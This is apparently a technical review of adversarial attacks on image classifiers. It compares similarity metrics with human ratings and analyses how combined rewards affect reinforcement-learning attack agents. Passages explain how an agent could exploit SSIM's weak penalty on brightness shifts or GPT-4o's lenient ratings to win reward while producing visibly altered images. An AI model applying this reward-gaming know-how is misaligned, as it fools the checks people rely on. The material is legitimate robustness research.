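### Metrics that disagree

Norms, SSIM and LPIPS measure different things, so they can rank the same images differently. For example, Hameed and György attacked a handwritten 3 in two ways and got images that were almost equally far from the original: 10.95 and 10.88 in L₁, 2.69 and 2.67 in L₂, and 1.0 and 0.99 in L∞. But the first image was nearly unrecognisable, while the second was still easy to read. SSIM clearly reflected this difference better than the norms did, with scores of 0.39 for the first and 0.58 for the second.

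It isn't always. These are some averages from the benchmark of transfer attacks, all at 16/255:

| Attack | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| MI | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 |
| BIA (trained generator) | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.400 |
| RFA | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 |

RFA builds its perturbations on a network trained on adversarial examples. Of all the attacks in the benchmark, it had the best SSIM and the second-worst PSNR. Its typical error was about 15 steps of brightness, so it changed most pixel values by nearly as much as the budget allowed. Zhao and colleagues think its SSIM stayed high because its perturbations are smooth and leave the picture's structure mostly intact.

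Whether RFA trades similarity for attack success depends on the similarity metric. RFA fooled the vision transformer on 73.3% of images, compared with 21.2% for PGD. Its images were also closer to the originals than PGD's according to SSIM, but more distorted according to LPIPS and PSNR.

For ST, Dai and colleagues also tried penalising the L₁ norm of the perturbation. With the momentum attack, this gave an LPIPS of 0.241, worse than the 0.198 they got by penalising the largest change. But the L₁ penalty gave a better NIQE score, 7.7 against 10.4. NIQE measures how natural an image looks without comparing it with the original, and lower is better. The best penalty therefore depends on whether the attacker wants the image to match the original or to look natural by itself.

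Even under a single metric, images with similar scores can look quite different. An SSIM near 0.7 is common in this field. PGD scored 0.714 in the benchmark with fine noise of about 10 brightness steps, and Dai and colleagues call PGD's images at this budget visually clean. A photograph of a boat that Wang and colleagues blurred scored 0.71, and the blur is obvious. SSIM also penalises fine noise less in heavily textured areas, so the score depends partly on the content of the picture. At a score of 0.7, a person can usually still recognise the object but may also notice the change, so QTRL's scores of 0.70 to 0.77 don't establish how visible its changes are.

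The similarity score also depends on which version of SSIM is used. Dai and colleagues' PGD images had an MS-SSIM of 0.953, while PGD images at the same budget in the benchmark had a plain SSIM of 0.714. The two experiments used different images and settings, but their PSNRs were within half a point of each other. Most of the gap probably arises because MS-SSIM also compares shrunken copies of the images, and shrinking averages out fine noise. A tester who requires a similarity of at least 0.9 would accept PGD at this budget under MS-SSIM but reject it under plain SSIM.

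### Human judges

The obvious way to check these metrics is to ask people, but testers seldom ask enough people. Zhao and colleagues had ten graduate students compare 3,000 pairs of attacked images, all made from ten photographs. The students generally judged the images from trained generators to be the worst, which agrees with most of the metrics. But the students all knew about adversarial examples, so they may have known what to look for.

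*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more careful procedure and applies it to six unrestricted attacks, which don't limit the norm of the pixel changes. Three change an image's colours, and the other three redraw parts of it with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples.

The researchers recruited participants online and required each to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could tell edited photographs from real ones. Participants then rated 50 real and 50 attacked images, mixed together, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images served as attention checks. After exclusions, the study had 34,600 ratings from 346 people.

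Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that real and attacked images look different and rejects it only if the data are strong enough. An attack passes if the test shows that the average rating of its images is within 0.2 points of the average for real images. Looking for a significant difference would not have been enough, because failing to find one might only mean that the study was too small.

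| Attack | Success against the victim | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

No attack came close to passing. Even AdvPP had a gap of 1.1 points, more than five times the margin. Earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible, often relying on automatic metrics or small surveys. The result may be partly due to the target network, since a robust network takes more distortion to fool than an ordinary one.

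In Fazlija and colleagues' results, the attacks that succeed more often against the victim mostly have lower imperceptibility ratings, although the researchers conclude that the two don't correlate. The rank correlation between success and rating is −0.83, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Six attacks are too few to rule out chance, but a seventh that they tested later also fits the pattern. It fooled the victim on only 3.6% of images and had a mean rating of −0.52, level with AdvPP. There does seem to be a trade-off across these attacks when people judge imperceptibility.

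Within each attack, the link almost disappears. For each image that fooled the victim model, Fazlija and colleagues counted how many of four other networks it also fooled and compared this count with the image's average human rating. The rank correlations ran from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv, so images that fooled more networks were slightly more noticeable under some attacks and slightly less noticeable under others. The researchers infer that fooling many models and fooling people are largely separate goals.

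That inference is reasonable for transfer, but it doesn't answer the broader question. The comparison leaves out every image that failed to fool the victim. Transfer also varied little in some cases, with 92% of SemanticAdv's images fooling none of the other four networks. And the comparison is between different images made with the same settings, whereas a trade-off concerns what happens to one image as the attack gets stronger.

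The evidence against the metrics is stronger. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 similarity metrics, including SSIM and LPIPS, with human ratings of individual images. TOPIQ did best overall. For the SemanticAdv attack, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46, while SSIM's was 0.07, the lowest of the 15. For the other five attacks, even the best metric reached only 0.10 to 0.27.

The researchers also ranked the attacks by combining eight automatic scores, most of which compare whole sets of images. NCF, which people found the easiest to spot, came first, and AdvPP, which they found the hardest, came second from last.

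Some of this disagreement arises because participants never saw the original beside the attacked image. They judged whether the image looked real, while SSIM and LPIPS measure how much it differs from the original. ACA redraws a scene so freely that its output only vaguely resembles the input, so the result can score badly on similarity and still pass for a photograph. The changes made by the six attacks are also very different from the faint noise that a norm budget allows, and the metrics may match human judgement better for that kind of noise.

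### Training on a flawed metric

A poor metric does more harm in a reward than in a test. Measuring SSIM once, after the attack, gives a somewhat misleading number. When SSIM is part of the reward, however, the agent tries thousands of changes and learns to favor those that lower the score least. If some visible changes barely affect SSIM, training will tend to find them.

SSIM penalises a shift in brightness only slightly. Random noise with the same squared error can lower the score about 60 times as much, which makes its penalty in a combined reward about 60 times as large at any value of λ. An agent that can fool the victim model by brightening or tinting large areas would therefore get most of the attack reward with almost no similarity penalty. Yet participants in SCOOTER rated such recolouring as obviously fake when NCF and cAdv produced it.

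Such an agent would also appear to have escaped the trade-off, because its success rate would rise while its SSIM stayed high. Only another metric or a human judge would reveal that the images had become easier to spot. This can happen without anyone aiming for it, as with RFA, which had the best SSIM in its benchmark while changing pixel values almost as much as the budget allowed.

Replacing SSIM with LPIPS would penalise some of these changes more, but LPIPS is computed with a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. Dai and colleagues cite work that does this, which is one reason they report nine metrics. It is safer to train on one metric and judge the results by others not used in the reward.

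Human ratings are too slow and expensive to use as the reward itself. A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215 and collects judgements from 50 people, whereas an agent needs a score at every step. Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can assess images, as a substitute at less than a fifth of a cent per image. Like people, it gave most of the attacks low ratings, but it gave AdvPP's images an average of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, where people had given them −0.52. An agent rewarded by GPT-4o's ratings could learn to sharpen edges and warp backgrounds as AdvPP does, and would get a good score for images that people tend to recognise as altered.

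## Do the two gradients really point in opposite directions?

Ma and Feng argue that any change that helps the attack must reduce similarity, so the gradients of the two goals conflict. We can test part of this claim with algebra, because SSIM takes a simple form when we write the altered image as the original plus δ.

### SSIM in terms of the perturbation

As before, the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to a window in the original image and the same window in the altered image. The average brightness of the two windows differs by the average of δ, so

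2μ₁μ₂ = μ₁² + μ₂² − mean(δ)²

This makes the top of SSIM's brightness fraction equal to the bottom minus mean(δ)². The fraction for contrast and structure works the same way, because the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

2σ₁₂ = σ₁² + σ₂² − var(δ)

For one window, then,

SSIM = [1 − mean(δ)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [1 − var(δ) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

Pochimireddy and colleagues derived their limit on contrast and structure from the right-hand bracket.

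Both bracketed factors in the SSIM formula equal 1 when δ is zero, and neither can exceed 1. SSIM in each window therefore has a smooth maximum at the unperturbed image, where its gradient is zero. SSIM for the whole image is an average over windows, so its gradient is also zero there. The gradient of the combined reward, ∇f + λ∇s, then equals ∇f for any λ, so the two goals have no first-order conflict at the start of an attack.

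The conflict appears as the perturbation grows. Near the untouched image, where SSIM is highest, doubling a perturbation roughly doubles the attack's gain but quadruples the drop in SSIM. If a perturbation of size s raises f by gs and lowers SSIM by ks², the combined reward changes by gs − λks², which is highest at s = g/(2λk). A larger λ makes the best perturbation smaller but never reduces it to zero. In the earlier invented example, the untouched image had the highest reward at high λ only because the agent had to choose from a few fixed perturbations. Dai and colleagues' penalty on the largest pixel change can stop an attack entirely because its slope doesn't shrink to zero as the perturbation does.

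There are two practical exceptions. First, if f is a probability, its gradient at a clean image is tiny, which may make the best perturbation too faint to matter. Second, QTRL's agent doesn't start at SSIM's maximum, because its autoencoder has already altered the image. SSIM's gradient is therefore nonzero from the first step, and some actions might improve both attack success and similarity by undoing the autoencoder's errors.

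### The same noise in two patches

How much a perturbation lowers SSIM depends on the image patch it is added to. For example, when pixel values range from 0 to 1, C₂ is 0.0009. Zero-mean noise with a variance of 0.0004 has a standard deviation of 0.02, or about five steps on the 0 to 255 scale. If the noise is uncorrelated with the image, the variance of the altered patch is the original variance plus 0.0004.

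In a nearly flat patch with a variance of 0.0001, such as clear sky, the second bracket is

1 − 0.0004 / (0.0001 + 0.0005 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.73

In a textured patch with a variance of 0.04, such as gravel, it is

1 − 0.0004 / (0.04 + 0.0404 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.995

The same noise lowers the similarity score about 54 times as much in the flat patch as in the textured one. To lower the textured patch's score to 0.73 as well, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 44 brightness steps.

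The second bracket also depends on the pattern of the noise. For noise of the same size in the flat patch, the bracket is 0.79 if the noise strengthens the faint pattern already there and 0.64 if it reverses that pattern.

SSIM's gradient also weakens once the noise is large. In the flat patch, SSIM falls fastest when the noise has a standard deviation of about five brightness steps. By 25 steps, the slope is only about a tenth as steep, because most of the similarity is already lost. An agent whose early perturbations are crude will therefore get only a weak signal from SSIM about how to repair them.

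Noise lowers SSIM much less in textured areas than elsewhere, but putting it there helps an attacker only if the victim model is sensitive to changes in those areas. Pochimireddy and colleagues compared where perturbations damage ImageNet photographs with the regions that GradCAM++ marks as important to the network's decision. With their SSIM-limited attack, 4.5% of pixels had clearly reduced SSIM, and 36% of those lay in the marked regions. For projected gradient descent with an L₂ budget, the figures were 30% and 17%. The victim's sensitive regions evidently overlap to some extent with the places where SSIM tolerates change, but part of the difference between the attacks may again come from the SSIM-limited attack stopping at the first wrong label.

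### Why the best compromise has opposed gradients

A perturbation of two numbers, δ₁ and δ₂, shows what opposed gradients mean. Let the attack gain be δ₁ + δ₂ and the similarity loss be ½(δ₁² + 9δ₂²). Both numbers then help the attack equally, but the second is much more visible. The attack needs a gain of 1.

An attacker who follows the attack gradient, (1, 1), raises both numbers equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). The least visible perturbation that works is (0.9, 0.1), which mostly raises the number whose changes are harder to see.

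| Perturbation | Attack gain | Similarity loss | Gradient of similarity | Cosine with attack gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.25 | (−0.5, −4.5) | −0.78 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.45 | (−0.9, −0.9) | −1 |

The two gradients are more strongly opposed at the better perturbation, (0.9, 0.1). At (0.5, 0.5), the attacker can still raise δ₁ and lower δ₂ by the same amount, which reduces the loss without changing the gain. At (0.9, 0.1), no change can reduce the loss while keeping the gain.

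The same holds for any two smooth goals. If neither gradient is zero and the cosine between them is above −1, a small step along the sum of the two gradients, each scaled to length 1, improves both goals. The current point therefore can't be on the Pareto front. Where both gradients are nonzero, every point on the front must have a cosine of exactly −1, apart from pixels that have reached the end of their range and can't move further. The same condition holds at the maximum of a combined reward, where ∇f + λ∇s is zero and the attack gradient is therefore −λ times the similarity gradient. An agent that has learned to maximize this reward perfectly will finish where the two weighted gradients cancel, so the cancellation doesn't indicate a fault in training.

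The cosine also does not measure how much similarity is lost for a given increase in gain. The perturbation (0.009, 0.001) has a gain of 0.01 and a loss of only 0.000045, yet its cosine is still −1. The amount of similarity lost depends on the relative lengths of the gradients. At (0.9, 0.1), the gradient of the similarity loss is 0.9 times as long as the attack gradient, so a small increase in gain reduces similarity by 0.9 times that increase. At (0.009, 0.001), the ratio is 0.009.

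This ratio can also show which part of SSIM causes the conflict. For one handwritten 4, Pochimireddy and colleagues calculated the equivalent multipliers for their two limits. The multiplier for contrast and structure was about 145 times the one for brightness, so almost all the conflict on that digit came from contrast and structure.

However, a cosine of −1 doesn't prove that a compromise is a good one. In real networks, which are more complex than the two-number example, a search can get stuck at a point that no small step improves, even though a much better image exists further away. Dunn and colleagues describe a trap of this kind, in which a generator relies on one small artefact. Such a trap can have the same cosine as a best compromise, so the only way to tell them apart is to check whether another search does better on both goals.

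Ma and Feng's plot is weaker evidence than the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, because it follows only the paths their attacks took. A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, so their slopes df/dδ and ds/dδ describe only one of many directions. Suppose the attack gradient is (1, 0) and the similarity gradient is (0, 1). The gradients are at right angles, and a step along (1, 1) improves both scores. But an attacker who steps along (1, −1) will see one score rise and the other fall, as in the plot. Since SSIM is highest at the original image, any path that starts there can only lower it.

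### Cosines measured on real networks

Researchers have measured the angle directly for the L₂ norm. With this norm, the similarity gradient points back along the perturbation, towards the original image. The attack gradient at the decision boundary, where the label changes, is perpendicular to the boundary. If the smallest successful perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Rony and colleagues point out that when the DDN attack reaches such a point, its gradient steps no longer change the perturbation's direction, so the attack adjusts only the length.

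*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) used this condition to improve DeepFool, an older attack. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations turned out to be far from perpendicular to the boundary. Expressed as the cosine between the two goals' gradients, the average result on CIFAR-10 was −0.14 for a ResNet-18 and −0.21 for a WRN-28-10, a wider and deeper network. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the goals were opposed, but only weakly.

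SuperDeepFool adds one operation to DeepFool. When DeepFool reaches a wrong label, SuperDeepFool keeps only the part of the perturbation that is perpendicular to the boundary. This usually moves the image back to the correct side, so DeepFool runs again from there. The cosines became −0.72 and −0.80. On the WRN-28-10, the median L₂ norm fell from 0.26 to 0.09, while the number of gradient computations per image rose from 14 to 25.

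So the attack with more strongly opposed gradients distorted the image far less. DeepFool overshoots the boundary by only about 10%, so most of its excess distortion must come from moving in the wrong direction. Using the cosine to measure harmful conflict would therefore favor DeepFool, even though it distorts the image more.

How an attack is programmed can matter as much as its design. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the smallest perturbation that any of them had found. One L₁ attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code but about 26% in another library, where it restarted five times by default and used up its allowed model evaluations before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. Plotting success against distortion for the second version would have shown a severe trade-off that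 had little to do with the victim model.

### How the cost depends on the victim

For a single image, attack success does not trade off gradually with similarity, because every perturbation below a certain size fails and at that size one succeeds. The Pareto front therefore has only two points, the untouched image and the smallest perturbation that works. Curves of success rate against distortion look smooth because that smallest size varies from image to image. Misclassification confidence does trade off gradually with similarity, and Cinà and colleagues call this trade-off inherent, since a more confident error tends to need a larger perturbation.

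How much similarity an attack must give up to succeed therefore depends on how far the image is from the nearest error, and this distance varies greatly between victim classifiers. The usual way to increase it is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples. The table gives the median smallest perturbation that SuperDeepFool found. The last two columns show the typical change to a pixel value if the attack spread that perturbation evenly across the image, and the resulting SSIM in the flat patch from the earlier example.

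| Victim | Training | Median L₂ norm | Typical change, in steps of 255 | SSIM in a flat patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with DDN | 0.73 | 3.4 | 0.86 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with SuperDeepFool | 1.01 | 4.6 | 0.77 |

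Adversarial training made the smallest successful perturbation 8 to 11 times larger. Against the ordinary networks, this perturbation reduces similarity negligibly. The ImageNet figure of 0.09 equals changing about 530 of a photograph's 150,000 pixel values by one step each. Against the defended CIFAR-10 networks, the noise would be noticeable in flat areas, though SSIM in the textured patch would still be about 0.996. Real perturbations are uneven, so these SSIM values are only a rough guide.

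SSIM measurements suggest that attacks on ordinary networks can succeed with little loss of similarity. The attack of Pochimireddy and colleagues fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image at an average SSIM of about 0.998. QTRL's average SSIM on CIFAR-10 was between 0.74 and 0.77, against networks that appear to have been undefended. If attacks on such networks can keep similarity nearly perfect, opposed gradients can't explain most of the similarity QTRL lost. Its autoencoder, its coarse actions and its very small number of queries are more likely causes.

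Attacks reduce similarity more on handwritten digits than on photographs, even when the classifier has no defence. The attack of Pochimireddy and colleagues fooled the classifier on 99.5% of digits at an average SSIM of 0.85, well below its score on photographs. Digits have perfectly flat backgrounds, where noise lowers SSIM most. Fooling a digit classifier also takes larger perturbations. In Rony and colleagues' tests, the median perturbation size for an undefended digit classifier was 1.39, a typical change of about 13 brightness steps per pixel. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the typical change was about half a step.

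### The strongest defended networks

A median doesn't reflect the images that are hardest to attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 30 adversarially trained networks with combinations of attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, using up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. When every pixel value could change by up to 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 network still classified 67.9% of images correctly. The best ImageNet network classified 54.1% correctly at a limit of 4/255. Under an L₂ limit of 0.5, the most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 77.1% of images correctly, whereas Rony and colleagues had reduced an undefended network to 0.1% at the same limit. RIBA's low success rate against a robust network is consistent with these results.

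A budget of 8/255 already noticeably reduces similarity. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured an average SSIM of 0.892 and an LPIPS of 0.067 for perturbations of that size. By LPIPS, this was comparable to cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it, and a minority of the changes were visible on close inspection. In the benchmark of transfer attacks, projected gradient descent with twice the budget produced images with an SSIM of 0.714. The loss of SSIM was therefore about 2.6 times as large at double the budget, though the images and attacks were different. An attacker has to go beyond 8/255 to fool the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the remaining two-thirds of images, and each further increase is likely to reduce similarity more.

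The type of change matters as well as the size. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 network classified 66.7% of images correctly under an L∞ budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% under an L₁ budget of 12, even though the first budget allows a total change of 96, eight times as much. The network had trained against small changes to every pixel and was much weaker against large changes to a few. An attacker limited to one kind of perturbation would face a very different trade-off from one who could choose.

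Defences can also leave the attacker fewer ways to rearrange a perturbation. When Shirian and colleagues capped each change at 4/255, APGD lost only about 5% of its successes against an undefended ResNet-50. APGD fooled a defended transformer on 21% of images under the same L₁ budget, and every cap they tried, even 64/255, removed more than 5% of those successes. The two networks have different designs, so adversarial training may not fully explain the difference. Another attack kept all its successes on the same transformer under the 4/255 cap, but it fooled the network on only 6% of images.

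At the far end of this range, the goals conflict by definition. If a classifier made mistakes only where people would, no perturbation could fool it and still leave the image looking the same. Some of the digits that Rony and colleagues altered to fool their most robust classifier looked like different digits to people, including a 0 that had become a 6.

### What to measure in a trained agent

To settle whether the goals oppose each other in reinforcement-learning attacks, researchers would need to compare an agent's images with the best ones it could have produced. They can use the victim's gradients for this, even if the agent has no access to them.

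The first step would be to find the Pareto front for the agent's own kind of action. For QTRL, that means a gradient search over the 384 numbers that its decoder turns into a photograph, to find the highest SSIM at which the label is wrong. Running several different searches and keeping the best result for each image would reduce the risk of mistaking a weak search for a real trade-off. A second front, with pixels free to change individually, would show how much the autoencoder reduces similarity.

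The next step is to compare the agent's finished images with the first front and compute the cosine between the two gradients, again with respect to the numbers the agent controls. If the images are close to the front and the cosine is near −1, the agent has learned well and the remaining loss of similarity is needed for the attacks to succeed. If they are far from the front and the cosine is well above −1, the agent is missing changes that would improve both success and similarity. If they are far from the front but the cosine is near −1, the agent is probably in a trap of the kind Dunn and colleagues describe.

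Ma and Feng's claim is about training, though, which changes the weights of a network instead of the pixels of one image. The relevant gradients are those of the expected attack and similarity rewards with respect to the weights, averaged over many images, and they may not behave like the gradients for a single image. An agent might learn to recognise textured areas and put its changes there, which would help both goals. Or two images might require opposite changes to the same weight, even though the two rewards conflict little on either image alone.

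Researchers would have to estimate this second cosine at regular points in training, over several runs, and against both ordinary and defended victims. Each estimate would need many episodes, because random errors in the two gradients push the measured cosine towards zero. If Ma and Feng are right to keep similarity out of early training, the cosine should be strongly negative while the policy is still poor. DeepFool's values were −0.14 and −0.21, so the two gradients may oppose each other much less than that when an attack is crude.

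## Does a combined reward destabilise reinforcement learning?

In *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Ma and Feng argue that attack success and perceptual similarity conflict, so a single reward for both makes training less stable. But a conflict between two properties of an image doesn't imply that learning will be less stable. Every trade-off involves a conflict, and if an agent reliably finds the best compromise, its reward has worked.

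Training is unstable if the agent's performance swings widely during a run, or if runs that differ only in their random seed end with very different results. An agent that settles into leaving every image unchanged is stable, even though it produces no attacks.

### What the step-by-step rewards add up to

The Min Norm agent of Domico and colleagues earns a combined reward at every step, equal to the change in the image's combined score Φ. The score rises as the victim loses confidence in the true class and falls as the image moves away from the original. Suppose an attack passes through images with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, and they add up to 0.6, the score of the last image, because the scores in between cancel:

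(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

The same cancellation happens in an attack of any length. Without discounting, the agent therefore has one coherent goal, to finish with a high combined score.

A discount γ changes this a little. For three steps, the return becomes

(1 − γ)Φ₁ + γ(1 − γ)Φ₂ + γ²Φ₃ − Φ₀

The weights on the three later images add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of their scores minus the starting score. With γ at 0.99, the last image of a 100-step attack has a weight of 0.37, and the 99 images before it share the remaining 0.63. The agent therefore gains by raising the score early, but it is still optimising a single score.

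Rewards for the level of similarity, unlike rewards for the change in it, don't cancel out. QTRL's second phase gives its similarity bonus at every step. If an image has an SSIM of 0.98 and the next action would fool the victim, waiting one step adds a bonus of 0.15, while the 1% discount reduces the success reward of 5 by only 0.05. The agent would therefore get more reward by delaying the error. QTRL's agents probably seldom faced this choice, since their images averaged well below the 0.95 at which the bonus starts. But the way a designer spreads a combined reward over time can give the agent a goal that nobody intended.

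### Why a beginner may learn to do nothing

Even a coherent goal can mislead an agent that isn't yet any good. Suppose the reward is 1 for fooling the victim, minus λ(1 − SSIM), and an attempt leaves the image with an SSIM of 0.7. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, its expected reward is

q − 0.3λ

Leaving the image alone earns 0. A beginner that succeeds 5% of the time and an expert that succeeds 99% of the time can therefore expect these rewards from an attempt:

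| Similarity weight λ | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | −1.15 | −0.21 |

Once λ exceeds about 0.17, a beginner gets more reward on average by doing nothing than by attempting an attack; for an expert, the threshold is 3.3. Between these values, the reward still favours the right goal, because a skilled attacker scores higher than an idle one, but a beginner is discouraged from attacking because its attempts score worse than doing nothing. When λ is 1, attempts yield more reward than doing nothing only after the agent has learned to succeed more than 30% of the time.

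The beginner can improve only by attacking images. If it attacks a share p of them, its average reward is p(q − 0.3λ), so while q is below 0.3λ, an algorithm that follows the slope of the reward will lower p. As the agent makes fewer attempts, q rises more slowly. The agent recovers only if q passes 0.3λ before the attempts nearly stop, which may depend partly on luck. Two runs of the same program could therefore end at opposite extremes, one attacking nearly every image and the other almost none, and this kind of instability matters to someone training an agent.

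This would explain why it can help to learn to attack first, as QTRL's agent does. By the time the similarity penalty is introduced, the agent is already skilled at attacking, and its expected reward is 0.69 per attempt. The explanation requires only that an agent always incurs the penalty and rarely gets the reward. The two gradients don't have to oppose each other on any particular image.

Rewarding partial progress makes the trap easier to escape. If the agent is rewarded whenever the victim's confidence drops, it can learn which changes help before it has ever caused an error. Small changes to the original image also lower SSIM very little. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several goals, describes the harder case, in which the agent is only rarely rewarded for one of its goals. That goal can be difficult to learn alongside the others, and agents may fail to reach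 its best values.

### The same trap in robots

Robot researchers have run the comparison that attack researchers need. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, trained simulated robots on the reward

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

where the behaviour reward favours movement that is smooth or saves effort. Some agents received the full reward from the start. The others learned the task alone until their progress levelled off, and then w rose gradually from zero to its target. Dividing the reward by 1 − w shows that targets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to a λ of 0.33, 1 and 3.

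On four robot-arm tasks with w at 0.25, agents trained with the full reward from the start succeeded 62.1% of the time, compared with 97.6% for agents that learned the task first. For a mobile robot, the rates were 52.4% and 65.8%, averaged over three values of w. When w was 0.75, both kinds of agent failed almost every arm task. These results roughly match the two thresholds, which predict that a moderate weight hinders only agents that start without the skill, and that a high enough weight makes skilled agents stop doing the task too.

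The timing of the switch is also consistent with this. Agents that switched after 250,000 steps did worse than those that switched later, but still better than agents trained on the full reward throughout. Once the agents had learned the task, the exact timing of the switch made little difference. In an earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), the advantage of learning in two stages grew with the weight of the extra reward terms.

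Training in two phases may help less in image attacks. Freitag and colleagues used three random seeds for their main results, and they cite a study of autonomous trucks in which a three-stage reward curriculum was largely ineffective. They found the method most useful where the extra reward terms stop the agent from exploring, but an attack agent may explore well without help. An attacker that gets hundreds of tries at an undefended network will often find an error by chance, whereas a robot that moves at random hardly ever picks up a cube.

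Several older experiments with one fixed penalty produced similar extremes. In one task from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and paid a penalty for leaving a safe zone. It accumulated huge penalties outside the zone when the penalty weight was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes robots that tended to stand still when the penalty was too high and move faster than intended when it was too low. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) tested a wide range of weights on five control tasks and found none that suited all five.

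These results show that the outcome of training can be very sensitive to the value of a fixed weight, but not why. At a weight of 5, the four-legged robot may have fallen into the beginner's trap, or standing still may have been the best policy. To tell which, the researchers would have had to take a robot that could already run, train it with the same reward, and see whether it stopped running.

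A high weight also makes learning noisier. An agent estimates its gradient from a limited number of episodes, so every estimate contains random error. Suppose the errors in the attack gradient and the similarity gradient are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. In the combined gradient the standard deviation is

√(1 + λ²)

which is about 10 when λ is 10. The attack's contribution to the gradient hasn't grown, so the agent needs about 100 times as many episodes to see it as clearly as before. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training agents under safety constraints, lists amplified gradient variance and overly cautious behaviour among the effects of large penalties. Of all the mechanisms here, this one comes closest to what people usually mean by unstable training.

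### Compromises that no weight selects

Even an agent that learns perfectly can jump between extremes. Suppose three invented policies are scored by success rate plus λ times average similarity. Subtracting λ(1 − average similarity) from the success rate would rank them in the same order.

| Policy | Success | Similarity | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave images alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
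| Moderate attack | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.9 | 2.65 |
| Heavy attack | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The moderate attack is never the best, because it beats leaving images alone only if λ is below 1.6 and beats the heavy attack only if λ is above 2.4. As λ passes 2, the best policy switches from attacking every image heavily to attacking none. A researcher who tried a λ of 1.9 and then 2.1 might well conclude that training was unstable, although the agent found the best policy both times. When λ is close to 2, these two policies score almost the same, so small random errors could decide which one a run ends up with.

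Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a continuous example. They minimise

cos x + c × sin x, for x from 0 to π/2

where cos x is the loss and sin x is the quantity that should stay small. For any c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is as large as it can be. For any c above 1 it is at 0, where the loss is as large as it can be. Suppose the requirement is that sin x be at most 0.5. The right answer is then π/6, with a loss of 0.87, and no value of c produces it. An explicit limit does.

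The usual defence of weighted sums is that an agent may choose at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when every policy must be deterministic, but not when policies may randomise. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends weighted sums on similar grounds. In the example, an agent could toss a coin for each image to choose between a heavy attack and no attack. It would succeed half the time with an average similarity of 0.75. That beats the moderate attack, which isn't on the Pareto front once such mixtures are allowed.

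I would be wrong, though, to treat the mixture as a compromise that a tester could use.

Half of its images are badly distorted and the rest are unchanged, so none has a similarity of 0.75. The weight λ can't set the proportions either, because every mixture of the two extremes scores exactly 2 when λ is 2, and one of the extremes scores highest at any other λ. Qiu and colleagues likewise call the results of a weighted sum less controllable.

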